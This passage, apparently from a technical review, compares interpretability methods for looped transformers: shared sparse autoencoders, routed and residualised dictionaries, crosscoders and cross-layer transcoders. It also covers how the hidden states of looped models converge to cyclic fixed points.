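Several groups have trained one dictionary on many layers of an ordinary transformer. This is probably harder than sharing a dictionary across iterations of a looped model. Layers 3 and 12 of an ordinary transformer apply different matrices to the hidden state, so the same feature could lie along a different direction at each layer. A looped model avoids this mismatch because it applies the same matrices at every iteration. Success across layers would therefore give some reason to expect that one dictionary can also work across iterations.

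The comparison is imperfect because ordinary transformers also have an advantage. Each layer adds its output to the incoming state, so neighbouring states differ only by one layer's output. Successive iterations of a looped model are a whole block apart, which is four layers in Huginn and 48 in Ouro. Huginn also passes its state through a learned matrix at the start of every iteration, so a direction doesn't carry over unchanged, and its starting state is random noise, which has no counterpart in an ordinary transformer. A good result across layers is therefore encouraging but inconclusive for looped models, and a bad one would be only weak evidence against sharing a dictionary across iterations.

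### A single autoencoder for every layer

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single TopK autoencoder on the states after every layer of a transformer, treating each state as a separate example. This is a shared dictionary with layers in place of iterations. They began with a design closer to a crosscoder, which joined the states from all layers into one input, but dropped it because a single code for all layers can't show how activations change from layer to layer.

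The experiments used five models from the Pythia family (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. By default, each dictionary had 64 latents for every dimension of the state and trained on a billion tokens. Only 32 latents in the whole dictionary could be active for any one state vector. State vectors get longer through the layers, so the vectors were standardised and the error was measured as a fraction of the variance.

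The dictionaries left 8% to 11% of the variance unexplained in the Pythia models, 21% in Gemma and 30% in Llama. Replacing a layer's state with its reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 0.40 to 0.57 in the Pythia models and by 1.48 in Gemma, even after about 2.5 times as much training. An increase of 0.5 multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 0.61 on average. Llama had the worst reconstruction but the smallest increase in loss, 0.35, so explained variance is a poor guide to the effect on the model's predictions.

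To compare the shared dictionary with per-layer ones, Lawson and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each layer of the three smallest Pythia models, with the same settings. The shared dictionary did about as well on each layer as the autoencoder trained on that layer, and its performance varied much less across layers than that of any separate autoencoder. Each separate autoencoder was as large as the shared one, so for the six-layer Pythia-70m, the shared dictionary had a sixth as many latents as the separate autoencoders combined.

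The comparison leaves out the last layer. Lawson and colleagues expected its states to be structured differently, because they represent only the model's next-token predictions. In Ouro, the same output layer is applied to the state at the end of every loop, so a dictionary trained on those states would be trained only on roughly the kind that was left out. A dictionary trained on states from the middle of the block would be closer to what they tested.

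### How long a latent stays active

Lawson and colleagues expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. Instead, on a single prompt, most latents were active at only one layer, though the layer could differ from one token to another. To measure this, they treated a latent's activations on one token as weights on the layer numbers:

P(layer l | token t, latent j) = z_j(t, l) / (sum of z_j(t, l′) over all layers l′).

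The variance of this distribution over layers is zero if the latent is active at only one layer. Pooling a latent's activations over 10 million tokens gave a variance between 54% and 88% of the total for all latents, depending on the model. On a single token, a latent's variance was about 1% to 10% of its pooled variance.

The runs may be longer than these percentages make them seem. In a 24-layer model with activations spread evenly over the layers, the total variance would be (24² − 1)/12 ≈ 47.9. If a typical latent's pooled variance is 80% of that, 1% of the pooled variance is about 0.4, which corresponds to equal activation at two or three neighbouring layers, and 10% corresponds to nearly seven. An average like this could also come from many latents active at one layer and a few with long runs.

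A feature that is active for only a short run of layers may still be present in later ones. Its direction may have changed, other features may have pushed it out of the 32 largest activations, or it may have shrunk relative to a state whose norm was growing. A shared dictionary for a looped model could also make features seem to disappear when they haven't, particularly under TopK.

The dictionary might also have learned a separate copy of each feature for each layer. Lawson and colleagues looked for pairs of latents with nearly parallel decoder vectors and found only slightly more than among random vectors. In an artificial dictionary made of noisy copies, such pairs were common. This is good evidence against near-duplicates, but the test can't detect copies of a feature whose direction changes a lot between layers, because their decoder vectors wouldn't be nearly parallel.

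Larger models had more similar states at neighbouring layers. The pooled variance also broadly rose with model size, and the entropy of the layer distribution rose slightly, but the proportion of layers at which a latent was active on at least 0.1% of tokens did not rise. With larger dictionaries, the variance share rose, while the entropy and the proportion of active layers fell.

If features mostly rotate between layers, converting every state to common coordinates before encoding it should keep latents active across more layers. Lawson and colleagues tried this with the tuned lens, a set of pre-trained affine maps (a matrix plus an offset) that convert each layer's state into the form used by the final layer. For a single token, activations spread over somewhat more layers relative to the pooled variance. But the pooled variance fell to between 37% and 41% of the total, so part of the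 relative increase comes from dividing by a smaller number. The effect on the loss was inconsistent. In Pythia-70m, replacing states raised the loss by 0.27 with the lens and 0.57 without it, but in Pythia-410m it raised the loss by 0.83 with the lens and 0.41 without it.

These experiments support sharing one dictionary across all passes through a tied block, mainly because of reconstruction quality and dictionary size. They don't establish that a shared latent will represent the same feature on every pass, because a dictionary can reconstruct every layer well while using different latents at each.

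### Choosing one layer for each token

*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a shared dictionary on one layer's state per token. RouteSAE, the method, adds up a token's states from all the candidate layers and uses a small learned matrix to turn the sum into a probability p for each layer. It then selects the state from the layer with the highest p, and the dictionary learns to reconstruct p times that state.

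The RouteSAE experiments used layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a 16-layer model, and a dictionary of 16,384 latents. With 64 latents active, the paper reports 22.5% more interpretable features than baseline autoencoders and a 22.3% higher interpretability score. The language model GPT-4o assigned the scores to 100 sampled features. A control with random routing also scored higher than the single-layer autoencoders, and sometimes produced more features than RouteSAE. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from training on several layers, regardless of how the router chooses among them.

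Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained RouteSAE on the same model and layers. Their router chose layer 3 for 99.4% of tokens, and they found slightly fewer interpretable features than with an ordinary autoencoder at layer 11. They argue that a router trained to reduce reconstruction error will choose the layer that is easiest to reconstruct. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, had reported routing weights that were highest at both ends of the range. The two findings could be compatible if layer 3 has the highest probability by a small margin on nearly every token, while the other layers keep substantial probabilities. The router can also reduce the loss without improving the reconstruction. The target is the state multiplied by p, the chosen layer's probability, so the error shrinks if the router keeps even its highest p low. With nine layers, p can fall to 1/9, which divides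 the squared error by 81 compared with p = 1.

ScopeSAE chooses the layer by its relevance to the model's prediction. For each candidate layer, Zeng and colleagues compute

s(l) = h(l) · (gradient of log p(next token) with respect to h(l)),

which estimates how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if the state were set to zero. The layer with the highest score supplies the training state. At 64 active latents, they report:

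| | TopK at layer 11 | RouteSAE | ScopeSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Change in next-token loss | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.20 |
| KL divergence from the original predictions | 109 | 83 | 495 |
| Interpretable features | 2,916 | 2,784 | 5,319 |
| Latents used at least once | 97.0% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Interpretability score (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.44 |

Their crosscoder used only 8.8% of its latents, though its features scored 4.16. Shi and colleagues found only about 200 interpretable features with their own crosscoder, but they caution that they had no official code and that their activation threshold may not have suited the crosscoder.

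The negative change in loss means that the model predicted text better with ScopeSAE's reconstructions than with its own states. Lawson and colleagues had already found a decrease of 0.08 with the tuned lens on Pythia-160m, although Zeng and colleagues believed that nobody had reported such a result before. ScopeSAE's loss still fell by 0.21 when measured against the model's own top prediction instead of the true next token, so knowledge of the true token doesn't explain the result.

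The reconstructions seem to make the model more confident in what it already predicts. The loss fell by 0.44 on tokens where the model's top prediction was right and rose by 0.14 where it was wrong. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to match the original predictions, KL divergence fell from 495 to 98 and the change in loss became +0.07, close to that of an ordinary autoencoder. For interpretability, a reconstruction that improves the predictions still departs from the model being studied, so the drop in loss shouldn't count as evidence of a more faithful dictionary.

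The feature count is more relevant to sharing. Zeng and colleagues also trained a separate TopK dictionary of the same size at every layer, and none produced more than 3,135 interpretable features. A dictionary trained on a mixture of layers can evidently make fuller use of its latents. However, the nine separate dictionaries for layers 3 to 11 produced 27,046 interpretable features. Many of these are probably the same feature learned several times, and without a count of distinct features, it isn't clear how many the shared dictionary misses.

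ScopeSAE covers nine layers, but for 87 of 100 sampled latents, all the strongest examples came from a single layer. For 95 of the 100, at least 80% of the strongest examples came from one layer. Lawson and colleagues measured a wide spread across layers over the dataset, but they counted all activations. A latent could activate weakly at many layers while its strongest examples come from one, so the two results may not conflict.

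Neither RouteSAE nor ScopeSAE can test whether a feature persists, because each token contributes only one state to training. On a looped model, they would choose one iteration per token, so they would not show how a feature's activation changes across iterations. One could run the trained dictionary on the other iterations afterwards, but it might reconstruct those states poorly. ScopeSAE's scores could help identify which iterations matter for a prediction.

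### Training only on what an earlier layer doesn't predict

Shared dictionaries avoid learning a persistent feature again at each layer by reusing its latent. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, keep a separate dictionary for each layer and instead remove what a linear prediction can account for. They select a few layers and fit an affine map from each to the next:

h(m+1) ≈ A h(m) + c

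r(m+1) = h(m+1) − A h(m) − c

Here m numbers the selected layers, and each pair of layers has its own A and c. The dictionary for layer m+1 trains on the residual r(m+1), and the reconstruction adds the predicted part back:

ĥ(m+1) = A ĥ(m) + c + r̂(m+1).

Only the dictionary for the first selected layer trains on the whole state, minus its average.

Residualising lowered explained variance on four layers of Pythia-1.4B. As the number of active latents per layer rose from 40 to 320, explained variance rose from 0.823 to 0.902 with ordinary per-layer dictionaries and from 0.780 to 0.864 with residualised ones. One reason is that errors carry forward. By the formulas above, the error at layer m+1 is A times the error at layer m, plus the new dictionary's own reconstruction error.

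Residualised dictionaries, however, gave a lower loss than ordinary ones at every sparsity when each dictionary received states from an unmodified run. With 320 active latents per layer, their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. Poduval and colleagues also replaced the layers in sequence during a single run, so that later dictionaries received states already altered by earlier replacements. In this test, ordinary dictionaries did better with the fewest active latents, and residualised ones did better with 160 and 320. In Gemma-2-9B, with 160 active latents, sequential replacement raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualised dictionaries and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones.

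Poduval and colleagues conclude that residualising directs the dictionary towards the parts of the state that the model uses. They may be right, but they don't compare the two methods at equal sparsity. At the fourth layer, an ordinary reconstruction uses up to 320 latents, while a residualised one also uses the codes of the three previous layers, for a total of up to 1,280. The fourth layer matters most because replacing its whole state overwrites the effects of earlier replacements. A fairer test would give the ordinary dictionary as many active latents at that layer as the residualised one uses across all four layers.

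The learned features were less redundant and mostly better for predicting labels such as a news article's topic. They were usually worse in a test of removing a misleading association by switching off selected latents.

### Residualising between iterations

In a looped model, the same method would predict each state from the one before it:

r(t+1) = h(t+1) − A h(t) − c.

Since the block is the same every time, one could fit a single A and c to all pairs of successive states, and train one dictionary on all the residuals. Nobody seems to have tried this, so what follows is reasoning from the equations.

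Suppose A is close to the identity matrix and c is close to zero, as they would be if most training pairs came from states that had nearly settled. The residual is then roughly the change made by one iteration. A feature that stays at constant strength through a four-iteration run would have the time course (1, 0, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 1, 1). A feature that starts at iteration 3 and stays would have (0, 0, 1, 0). The dictionary would record when features arrive, and later zeros would mean that nothing had changed. Since activations can't be negative, the dictionary would need another latent pointing in the opposite direction to represent a feature fading.

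Finding out whether a feature is still present would require adding up its past contributions, each multiplied by A once for every iteration since. These powers of A would serve the same purpose as the decoders of the lag-tied CLT, with far fewer weights. But errors would also add up, so a long run might need an occasional check against a dictionary of full states.

Residualising would also reduce the bias towards settled states, because their residuals are close to zero and contribute little to the loss. Poduval and colleagues rescale each layer's residuals to a standard size. Copying this step would remove that benefit, and at a settled iteration it would mostly magnify noise.

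Separating what the state retains from what input injection supplies again would require changing the injected input partway through a run. Residualising wouldn't separate them, because the map can predict both from h(t). Including the injected input in the regression wouldn't do so reliably either, because h(t) contains much of the same information.

A linear map can also predict features that are new. Suppose the block computes an answer at iteration 3 that had no direction of its own before then, but is close to a linear function of the state at iteration 2. The map could then predict most of the answer, leaving so little in the residual that the residual dictionary would be unlikely to learn a latent for it. A dictionary of residuals can therefore miss new features, so it would work best alongside a shared dictionary trained on the full states.

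## Experiments with crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders in ordinary transformers

Unlike a shared dictionary, a crosscoder can follow a feature whose direction changes, so researchers can use it to measure how common such changes are. They have trained crosscoders mainly on ordinary transformers, so the results apply to iterations of a repeated block only by analogy.

### Crosscoders against per-layer autoencoders

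Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on the states of all 18 layers of a language model and compared it with 18 separate autoencoders, using the same sparsity penalty for both. They describe the work as preliminary.

With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss than the separate autoencoders, counting both squared error and the sparsity penalty. But at that size it takes 18 times as much computation per token to train. At equal compute, the separate autoencoders did better, and with large compute budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

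Lindsey and colleagues also counted the latents active on a token across the whole model, summing over the 18 autoencoders. By this measure, the crosscoder was much sparser at a given squared error. Part of the advantage comes from the counting method, since a feature that persists through all 18 layers counts 18 times for the autoencoders and once for the crosscoder. The method is still sensible if the aim is a short description of the whole run.

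They tried two designs that use less compute. The first limits each latent to a window of neighbouring layers. As they widened the window from one layer to all 18, the loss changed roughly linearly, so no window size was especially compute-efficient. The second, the weakly causal crosscoder, used compute slightly more efficiently than the acausal version but was three to four times less efficient in its use of latents. In a looped model, the weakly causal design would allow a latent to be computed before later iterations have run, but it would use latents less efficiently. This inefficiency might be smaller with four iterations than with 18 layers.

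A low average error can hide poor performance at particular layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a crosscoder with 1,536 latents, trained at 17 sites in a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. Loss recovered fell from over 0.9 at the first layer to 0.13 at the last. The dictionary was very small, with only two latents per dimension of the state, which probably accounts for some of the drop. The drop may also be partly due to the lack of later layers to correct an error in the last one.

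### Norm profiles and drifting directions

In a random sample of 50 latents from the 18-layer crosscoder, most decoder norm profiles peaked at one layer and declined on both sides. Some dropped suddenly, while many stayed substantial across most or all layers. A gradual rise could mean that several layers compute the feature together, or that one layer computes it and later layers amplify it. The profile alone doesn't show which.

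Most latents' decoder vectors also changed direction substantially between layers, even layers where both vectors were long, though they remained much more similar than chance would predict. Some latents kept a stable direction for as long as they were present, while others persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. This may help explain why latents in the multi-layer SAEs of Lawson and colleagues were usually active at only one layer for a given token.

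To look for the source of the drift, Lindsey and colleagues used their crosscoder for the input and output of a feed-forward network. Its latents fell into three clear groups: input only, output only and both. In the third group, the latents' input and output directions had a weak positive correlation. They conclude that feed-forward networks pass many features along, changing only their direction.

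Looped models may have less drift than ordinary ones, because the same weights have to detect a feature at every iteration, but this is only an inference.

A comparison of two language models gives some indirect support. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. For almost all latents that both models shared, the two decoder vectors were closely aligned. Similar weights evidently go with similar directions. However, the two states also came from the same depth, unlike states from different iterations.

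In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report that when a crosscoder compares two models, latents exclusive to one model tend to activate on many tokens and mix several meanings. If the same happens when a crosscoder compares iterations, a latent whose norm profile is concentrated on one iteration may be an artefact of training instead of a feature that emerges and fades.

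### How many layers a latent depends on

A decoder norm profile shows where a latent writes, which can differ from where it reads. Demou and colleagues measure the second by setting one layer's state to zero at the crosscoder's input and recording how much the latent's activation changes:

S_i(l) = average over tokens of |z_i − z_i with layer l set to zero| / z_i

functional coherence of latent i = (S_i(1) + … + S_i(L)) / (the largest S_i(l)).

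With eight layers, the score ranges from 1, when the activation depends on a single layer, to 8, when it depends equally on all of them. Norm coherence is the same ratio computed from the lengths of the decoder vectors.

On Pythia-410M, a standard crosscoder had an average norm coherence above 7 and an average functional coherence of about 2, meaning that its latents wrote to nearly all eight layers but took their activation from about two. Demou and colleagues regard this as a failure to learn features that span layers.

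That conclusion seems too strong. If a feature persists through eight layers, a crosscoder can detect it at one of them and still reconstruct it correctly at all eight. Every latent in a weakly causal crosscoder reads a single layer, so its functional coherence is 1 by design, even if its feature lasts to the end of the model. A high score can also be misleading. If a latent is only just active enough to be selected, removing any one layer may switch it off, giving it a score of 8 even if the layers contribute unequally.

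The measure would be especially hard to interpret for a looped model that settles, because its nearly equal states leave the encoder weights ambiguous. A latent could then score high or low depending on the initialization, even when it detects the same feature.

### Factorised and masked crosscoders

Demou and colleagues combine low-rank factorisation with layer masking and call the result an "fmxcoder". In the simpler of their two factorisations, the decoder weight for coordinate j of the state, latent i and layer l is

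D[j, i, l] = W[j, 1] U[i, 1] V[l, 1] + … + W[j, R] U[i, R] V[l, R].

Each of the R terms combines a direction in the state (a column of W) with a pattern of strengths across layers (a column of V). U determines how much of each term a latent uses. The encoder has the same form but its own factors. The main results use a tensor ring, which replaces the three numbers in each term with small matrices so that the same layer pattern can act differently for different latents.

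Masking hides each layer's state from the encoder with probability p during training, so a latent that relies on a single layer fails whenever that layer is hidden.

They tested both changes on eight middle layers of four language models. Every crosscoder had 16,384 latents, with an average of 64 active per token, and the factorised versions had about as many weights as the standard one. The table gives the mean squared error, followed by the average F1 score (in percent) on six text classification tasks. Each classification uses only the latent that best separates the classes.

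| | Per-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorised, no masking | Factorised, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 0.53 / 65.7 | 0.64 / 67.6 | 0.32 / 78.3 | 0.33 / 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.03 / 65.0 | 0.05 / 47.4 | 0.03 / 74.3 | 0.03 / 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.22 / 64.6 | 0.31 / 47.0 | 0.22 / 78.4 | 0.23 / 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1.58 / 64.8 | 3.29 / 51.2 | 2.03 / 81.9 | 2.07 / 73.0 |

Factorisation cut the standard crosscoder's error by roughly 25% to 50%. The factorised crosscoder's error was lower than that of per-layer autoencoders on GPT2-Small, about the same on the Pythia models and still higher on Gemma. The matched settings suggest that each autoencoder, like the crosscoder, had 64 active latents per token. If so, eight autoencoders could use 512 per token, so equal error is a good result for the crosscoder.

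The F1 scores are also good, though a crosscoder latent can draw on eight layers and an autoencoder latent on only one. This advantage can't fully explain the scores, because the standard crosscoder also has it and scores below the autoencoders on three of the four models.

Demou and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each latent responds to a meaning, such as US states and cities, or to a surface pattern, such as digits. The standard crosscoders had 128 to 405 latents judged to respond to a meaning, and the masked, factorised ones had 1,195 to 3,319. They caution that the judge isn't always reliable on this distinction and that they trained each main variant only once.

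On Pythia-410M, factorisation alone left functional coherence at about 2, and adding masking with p = 0.05 roughly doubled it. But masking lowered the F1 score on every model, so the best F1 scores came from factorised crosscoders without masking. On Pythia-410M, that crosscoder's latents depended on about as few layers as the standard one's, so low functional coherence is unlikely to be why standard crosscoders do badly at classification. A more likely cause seems to be that nothing connects a latent's weights at different layers.

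### Tied and missing iterations

Nobody seems to have trained an fmxcoder on a looped model, so this subsection is inference. With iterations in place of layers, the simpler factorisation can be written as

D(t) = W diag(v(t)) Uᵀ,

where diag(v(t)) is a diagonal matrix of R strengths for iteration t, and W and U are the same at every iteration. If v(t) never changes, each latent keeps one direction throughout, as in a shared dictionary. If v(t) does change, directions can change too. This suits a reused block, since the shared weights make it plausible that most directions stay the same while some drift.

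An extra iteration also adds few weights. Demou and colleagues used R = 14,557 for Pythia-1.4B, whose state is as wide as Ouro's. At that rank, another iteration adds about 29,000 weights to the encoder and decoder together, compared with 67 million in a standard crosscoder with the same number of latents. One could therefore fit the strengths for a later iteration on little data while keeping W and U fixed.

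The whole factorisation can also shrink. On Pythia-410M, cutting the number of weights to an eighth raised the error of the simpler version by about 40%, to roughly the level of the full-size standard crosscoder. A similar cut to the 2.15-billion-weight, 16-iteration crosscoder from the earlier comparison would leave about 268 million weights, twice as many as the shared dictionary. But a small R limits how much directions can differ between iterations, so if a heavily compressed crosscoder finds stable directions, the compression may be the reason.

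Factorisation doesn't solve the timing problem, because each latent still has only one activation per token.

To prepare a crosscoder for runs that stop early, training would have to hide the final iterations together, which independent masking almost never does. If masking hides each of eight iterations independently with probability p = 0.05, it hides exactly the last four on about five tokens in a million, or roughly 2,500 tokens in a training set of 500 million.

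Masking could also make features look more persistent than they are. If a feature is present at every iteration, the crosscoder can recover it when one iteration is masked. If it is present only at iteration 3, masking that iteration may remove all evidence of it. Training will then tend to assign latents to persistent features rather than brief ones. Anyone using a masked crosscoder to study persistence should also train an unmasked one for comparison.

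### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Crosscoders of states can show that a feature is present at several layers, but not how one feature leads to another. Ameisen and colleagues studied the latter with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). They trained CLTs with up to 10 million latents on an 18-layer model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A CLT can replace all the model's feed-forward networks while attention runs as normal. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since they included only ones that the original model had answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents matched the original model less often.

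Half isn't enough for explaining a particular answer. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the CLT's reconstruction error at every layer and token. They also hold attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers at their values from the original run. The result reproduces the original output exactly, and latents affect each other linearly up to their activation thresholds. An attribution graph records these effects. Its nodes are active latents, input tokens, errors and possible outputs, and the edge from latent s to latent t has the weight

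(activation of s) × (the effect of one unit of s on the input to t).

The second factor sums everything that s writes at the layers before t, after it has passed through the frozen network to t's input. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes while losing 20% of the behaviour the graph explains, but it can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

Draye and colleagues attribute part of this size to similar features that appear at many layers. They say that CLTs give much more compact graphs, but they don't measure the reduction. Suppose a looped model writes the same feature at each of 16 iterations, and a later latent reads it. A graph with a separate node for each iteration could have 16 nodes for the feature, 120 edges among them and 16 edges to the later latent. A CLT could represent all this with one node and one edge. With only four iterations, the first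 graph would have four nodes for the feature and 10 edges in total.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, used CLTs to find where features become common to several languages. They trained 12-layer models on text in five languages and measured how evenly each latent's activations were spread across those languages. The spread was most even in the middle layers, while activations near the beginning and end were more specific to one language. Because each CLT latent is assigned to the layer it reads from, this profile shows where latents activate but doesn't measure how long their effects last.

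### CLTs against per-layer transcoders

In an image model, CLTs had little or no advantage. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, compared them with per-layer transcoders on CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer model that matches images with text. Its input consists of patches of the image and one extra token, whose final state represents the whole image. They replaced the feed-forward networks either for this summary token alone or for all tokens, and then measured classification accuracy without further training. These are the results, in percent, with all 12 layers replaced:

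| | Original | Summary token: transcoders | Summary token: CLT | All tokens: transcoders | All tokens: CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.40 | 61.74 | 53.89 | 51.12 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.22 | 43.36 | 39.54 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.46 | 80.86 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

The CLT was less than half a point more accurate than the set of transcoders when it replaced only the summary token's computation, and 0.4 to 2.8 points less accurate when it replaced everything. With 12 layers, a CLT has 78 decoder matrices and a set of transcoders has 12, so the CLT's extra weights added very little accuracy.

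The results for all tokens may reflect how errors spread. Chatzoudis and colleagues trained their transcoders on states from the unmodified model, but during replacement each layer receives states already altered by earlier replacements. A latent that activates wrongly in a per-layer transcoder directly affects only that layer's output, while in a CLT it also directly affects every later layer. In a looped model, a mistake at the first iteration could likewise affect all later iterations. These results don't contradict the better token matches that Ameisen and colleagues found, because the models, sparsity rules and tests all differed. But they do mean that the main reason to use a CLT has to be what it shows about computation across layers.

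Chatzoudis and colleagues tested that account by measuring how much each source layer contributed to the CLT's reconstruction of the last layer. On ImageNet-100, replacing only the last layer with the full reconstruction gave 80.54% accuracy. Removing the largest contribution for each image lowered accuracy to 74.94%, while keeping only the four largest gave 80.56%. The measured contributions therefore show which parts of the reconstruction matter for accuracy. But the experiment changes only the CLT's output, not the model's earlier layers, so it can't show that the model itself performed the corresponding computation at those layers.

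### Whether CLT circuits match the model's own

The main published objection to CLTs is that they can predict the right outputs while describing the wrong computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model and argues that widely used sparsity penalties can favour the wrong description.

Suppose a model identifies a book's author at one layer, and at the next uses the author to find a birthplace. A faithful description needs one latent that reads the book and writes the author, and another that reads the author and writes the birthplace. A CLT can instead use a single latent that reads the book, writes the author at the first layer and writes the birthplace at the second. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each latent by

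λ tanh(c × (length of all its decoder vectors joined together) × (activation)).

Since tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active latent adds about λ to the sparsity penalty however many layers it writes to. The faithful version adds about 2λ and the shortcut about λ. But the shortcut needs a separate latent for every book, while one birthplace latent could serve all the books by the same author. Shortcuts are therefore likely to appear mostly for common inputs and in large dictionaries.

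The lag-tied CLT wouldn't prevent such shortcuts between iterations, because a latent could still write the author immediately and the birthplace one iteration later.

Preliminary evidence also comes from real language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour. When they do, at least one of the descriptions must be misleading, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone.

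Developers of these methods had already acknowledged the general risk. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the causal description from such a crosscoder probably differs from that of the underlying model. Ameisen and colleagues note that matching the original output exactly doesn't guarantee the same mechanism, so they change latents in the original model and compare the effects with those expected from the graph. For a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, the graph shows one path from his name and another from the word "sport". Suppressing the latents on either path had a large effect on the answer "basketball" and a smaller one on the other path, as expected from the graph. Across prompts, Ameisen and colleagues found general qualitative agreement, with some deviations. Harrasse and colleagues similarly report that they could switch the output language by changing a small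 set of late-layer latents.

These experiments are good evidence that the latents influence the output. They are weaker evidence about the number of steps in between, because Ameisen and colleagues change what a latent writes across a range of layers without recomputing the model's feed-forward outputs within that range. If the range covers both layers in the book example, suppressing the shortcut latent directly removes its contributions to both the author and the birthplace, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model needed the author to find the birthplace.

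A more direct test would remove the author from the real state after the first step and let the next step run normally. If the birthplace then disappears, the model was using the author. In a looped model, one could do this between two iterations. A single transcoder shared by all iterations would be a useful second check, since each latent writes only at the iteration where it reads and so can't write a later result in advance.

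## How hidden states change from one iteration to the next

A shared dictionary depends on features keeping roughly the same direction at every iteration, but most measurements of looped models concern whole states instead of individual features. They show how far a state moves between iterations and whether the same weights perform the same function each time. One dictionary should fit every iteration if the states barely move. It might still fit if they move a lot, but state measurements alone can't show whether it does.

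### Cyclic fixed points

A fixed point of a block is a state that the block returns unchanged. Suppose that the block consists of layers B₁ to B_k and that X is a fixed point:

B_k(… B₂(B₁(X)) …) = X.

Let Y = B₁(X) be the state after the first layer. Applying B₁ to both sides gives

B₁(B_k(… B₂(Y) …)) = Y.

So Y is also a fixed point of the same loop started one layer later. Repeating the argument gives a fixed point for every layer. These points need not be equal, so a converged model can still change its state at every layer, as long as it goes through the same k states in each iteration. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cyclic fixed point.

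They looked for such cycles in four models, using 256 problems from GSM8K. The models included Retrofitted Llama, an ordinary Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one, and Parcae, a looped model trained from scratch. For each layer, they measured the distance between the state at each iteration and the state at iteration 128, which they treated as an approximate fixed point. The states converged quickly in three of the models but kept drifting in Ouro.

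| | Retrofitted Llama | Parcae 770M | Huginn-0125 | Ouro-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical loops in training | 32 | 8 | 32 | 4 |
| Input injection | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Normalisation after each loop | no | no | yes | yes |
| Reaches a fixed point | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Correlation with an ordinary model's mixing | 0.89 | 0.81 | −0.24 | 0.47 |

Once a token's state has converged at layer 3, a dictionary receives almost the same vector there at iterations 20 and 21, so the same latents can describe both. Layers 3 and 4 still produce different vectors, no matter how many iterations the model runs. Convergence is therefore a reason to share a dictionary across iterations at one physical layer, but it gives little reason to share one across the layers of the block. Sharing across layers may still work, since Lawson and colleagues found that one dictionary could reconstruct most layers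 of an ordinary transformer about as well as separate ones.

The last row of the table gives another reason to expect different features at different layers. Blayney and colleagues give each layer a mixing score, which is 0 when every token attends to a single token and 1 when each token attends equally to all the tokens it can see. In ordinary transformers, this score varies with depth in a characteristic way, and researchers call the resulting phases stages of inference. A high correlation means that one iteration of the loop goes through much the same stages as an ordinary model over its whole depth. The correlation for Retrofitted Llama is partly inherited, because the comparison is with the model it was made from, but Parcae learned its stages from scratch.

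Ouro-2.6B's developers made its 48-layer block by duplicating the 24 layers of the 1.4-billion-parameter model partway through training. Blayney and colleagues found that each half of the block goes through the stages separately. Layers 1 and 25 would therefore be good candidates for sharing a dictionary, if any two distant layers can.

Attention patterns should also settle once the states do. If a layer's input changes by δ between iterations, its attention weights change by at most

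B κ δ / √d,

where B is an upper bound on the size of the input, κ is the size of the layer's combined query and key matrix, and d is the width of an attention head. In the four models, over eight loops, each layer's attention pattern was most similar to its own pattern in other iterations. This held even for Ouro. It matters for features because a layer that keeps attending to the same tokens will tend to keep copying the same kind of information.

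### What makes a state converge

Blayney and colleagues tested 12-layer models with random weights to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Most of the normalisation schemes they tried led to a fixed point with input injection, but none did without it. Ouro's scheme was unstable even with injection.

For models that don't normalise the state, they explain part of this by writing the update as

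h(t+1) = A h(t) + B e + (nonlinear terms),

where e is the injected input. Without injection, A is the identity matrix, so the linear part never forgets anything. With it, A is part of a learned matrix, and old contents fade if its spectral radius (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues) is below 1. In Retrofitted Llama, the spectral radius is 0.48.

Blayney and colleagues don't discuss what that number implies for persistent features. Since 0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025, the linear part of the update would retain only a few percent of a feature after five iterations. If the feature is still at full strength, the block or the injected input must have written it again. A feature whose strength stays constant in this model would then be maintained by repeated rewriting far more than by storage.

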